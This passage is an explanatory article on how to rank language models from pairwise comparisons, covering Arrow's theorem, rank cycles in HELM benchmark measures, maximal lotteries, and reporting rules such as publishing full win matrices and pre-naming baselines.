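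If a Condorcet winner exists, the method's best solution gives it the highest score, which Elo doesn't guarantee. Across 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, the method's orders differed from the best possible one on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs. It also came closest to the best order on held-out data from 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. These tests show that the method works well on the problem it was designed to solve, but not that its rankings of language models agree with people better than those from a Bradley–Terry fit.

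The method behind it isn't clone-proof either. The table below compares each method's first choice. In the uneven cycle, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%.

| Method | 55/60/80 example | Uneven cycle | Uneven cycle with two extra copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin with Bradley–Terry | B | B and C tie | C |
| Fewest contradictions | A | B | C |
| Nash averaging | A | Three-way tie | All tie |
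| Maximal lottery | A, 100% | B, 50% | B, 50% |

In the uneven cycle, the order B, C, A contradicts only the narrow majority for A over B. With three versions of A, that order contradicts this majority three times, and placing C first violates the majority preferences less.

### What does Arrow's theorem rule out?

No ranking method can have every property an evaluator might want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a precise version of this in 1950. Suppose there are at least three systems and at least two voters, each of whom ranks all the systems. The voters could be people, or prompts on which a judge has ranked every answer. No rule for combining the rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

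- It works for every possible combination of rankings and always returns a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two systems.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Head-to-head majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce a cycle. Average win rates, Bradley–Terry scores and fixed baselines all fail the third, independence of irrelevant alternatives. A fixed baseline can also fail the second. If A and B both always beat a weak baseline, they tie at 100%, even if A's answer is better than B's on every prompt.

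The theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to work on all possible rankings, but it doesn't show that a particular leaderboard is wrong. It applies only to methods that use rankings and return a ranking. An evaluator who averages marks out of ten can satisfy the third condition in practice, because adding a system needn't change the other systems' marks, but then has to assume that different judges' marks mean the same thing. Maximal lotteries avoid the theorem by returning probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using them to train language models and notes that they satisfy a probabilistic version of independence.

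### When is a consistent ranking possible?

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ask how often real benchmarks run into these problems. They used HELM's results for 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. On formal logic, for instance, the measures ranked three models as follows:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
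|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three measures. The researchers found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects by searching over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures.

The 89% figure means that someone who looks for a cycle can usually find one, not that 89% of rankings contain one. The answers in this example averaged between one and two bytes, so the vote for "short answers" depends on whether a model adds a stray character to its choice of A, B, C or D. Few people would give this difference the same weight as accuracy.

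Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles but makes the order depend on which other models are included. On high school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

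They then test three patterns that are enough to prevent cycles in majority voting:

- The models can be placed along a line, such as from small to large, so that each measure has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
- Any group of models can be split in two so that each measure puts one part entirely above the other, even if the measures disagree about which part is better.
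- Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The proofs for the first two patterns require an odd number of measures. When one of the patterns holds, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

Across 3,486 combinations of models and measures, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects 46.5% of the time. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because most sets contained only three to five models, and four of the six measures were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. With two of these accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, rankings were consistent 99.9% of the time, probably because the two accuracy measures nearly always agreed and outvoted the third. With one accuracy measure and two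 efficiency measures, the figure fell to 80.8%.

Preference benchmarks treat hundreds of prompts as voters, so these patterns will rarely hold exactly. The researchers' fallback procedure is more useful there. It first checks whether the majority results form a consistent ranking. If they don't, it looks for a system that beats every other. If there isn't one, it reports the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. Of 80 data sets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning results, only four showed one of the patterns. But 40 had a consistent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set.

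The 20 models that Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared on AlpacaEval had no cycles in their overall win rates. An evaluator could therefore rank them by who beats whom, apart from ties such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. This ranking doesn't depend on the baseline or on which other models are in the pool, but it requires a result for every pair. It also treats a 51% win rate the same as a 90% one, so close pairs need enough prompts to rule out chance.

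### Reporting rules that need no new mathematics

Readers can apply any of these methods themselves if the evaluator publishes the full win matrix, a table of every system's win rate against every other, along with the number of comparisons behind each win rate. For 20 systems, that is 190 separate win rates. Xu, Ruis and colleagues print their matrix in an appendix, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released about 900,000 individual judgments. Arena doesn't publish a complete matrix for its current leaderboard.

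Before seeing any results, the evaluator should also name the opponents and specify each one's model version, instructions and tools, as well as the number of comparisons. Otherwise someone with 20 possible baselines can try them all and report the most flattering one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard largely meet this rule, because a developer who uses the default settings can't choose the opponent. Developers can still choose which of the two benchmarks to report.

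At least one opponent should be the strongest available rival. An evaluation can still use the recommended mid-ranked baseline to rank the whole field, and add a separate comparison with the rival to test the claim that people will remember. At Arena-Hard's price, the extra comparison adds about $20. OpenAI followed a version of this rule in 2022 when it tested InstructGPT against improved versions of GPT-3 as well as the plain model.

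Finally, the evaluator can show the ranking under several baselines. WildBench reports separate scores for its three baselines, which show that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B swap ranks depending on the baseline. With a full matrix, this requires no extra comparisons, because each column gives the ranking under one baseline. In the 55/60/80 example, C comes last in every column, while A leads B in two and trails in the third. The evaluator can report that C is the weakest, that the order of A and B depends on the opponent, and that A beats B 55% of the time when the two meet.
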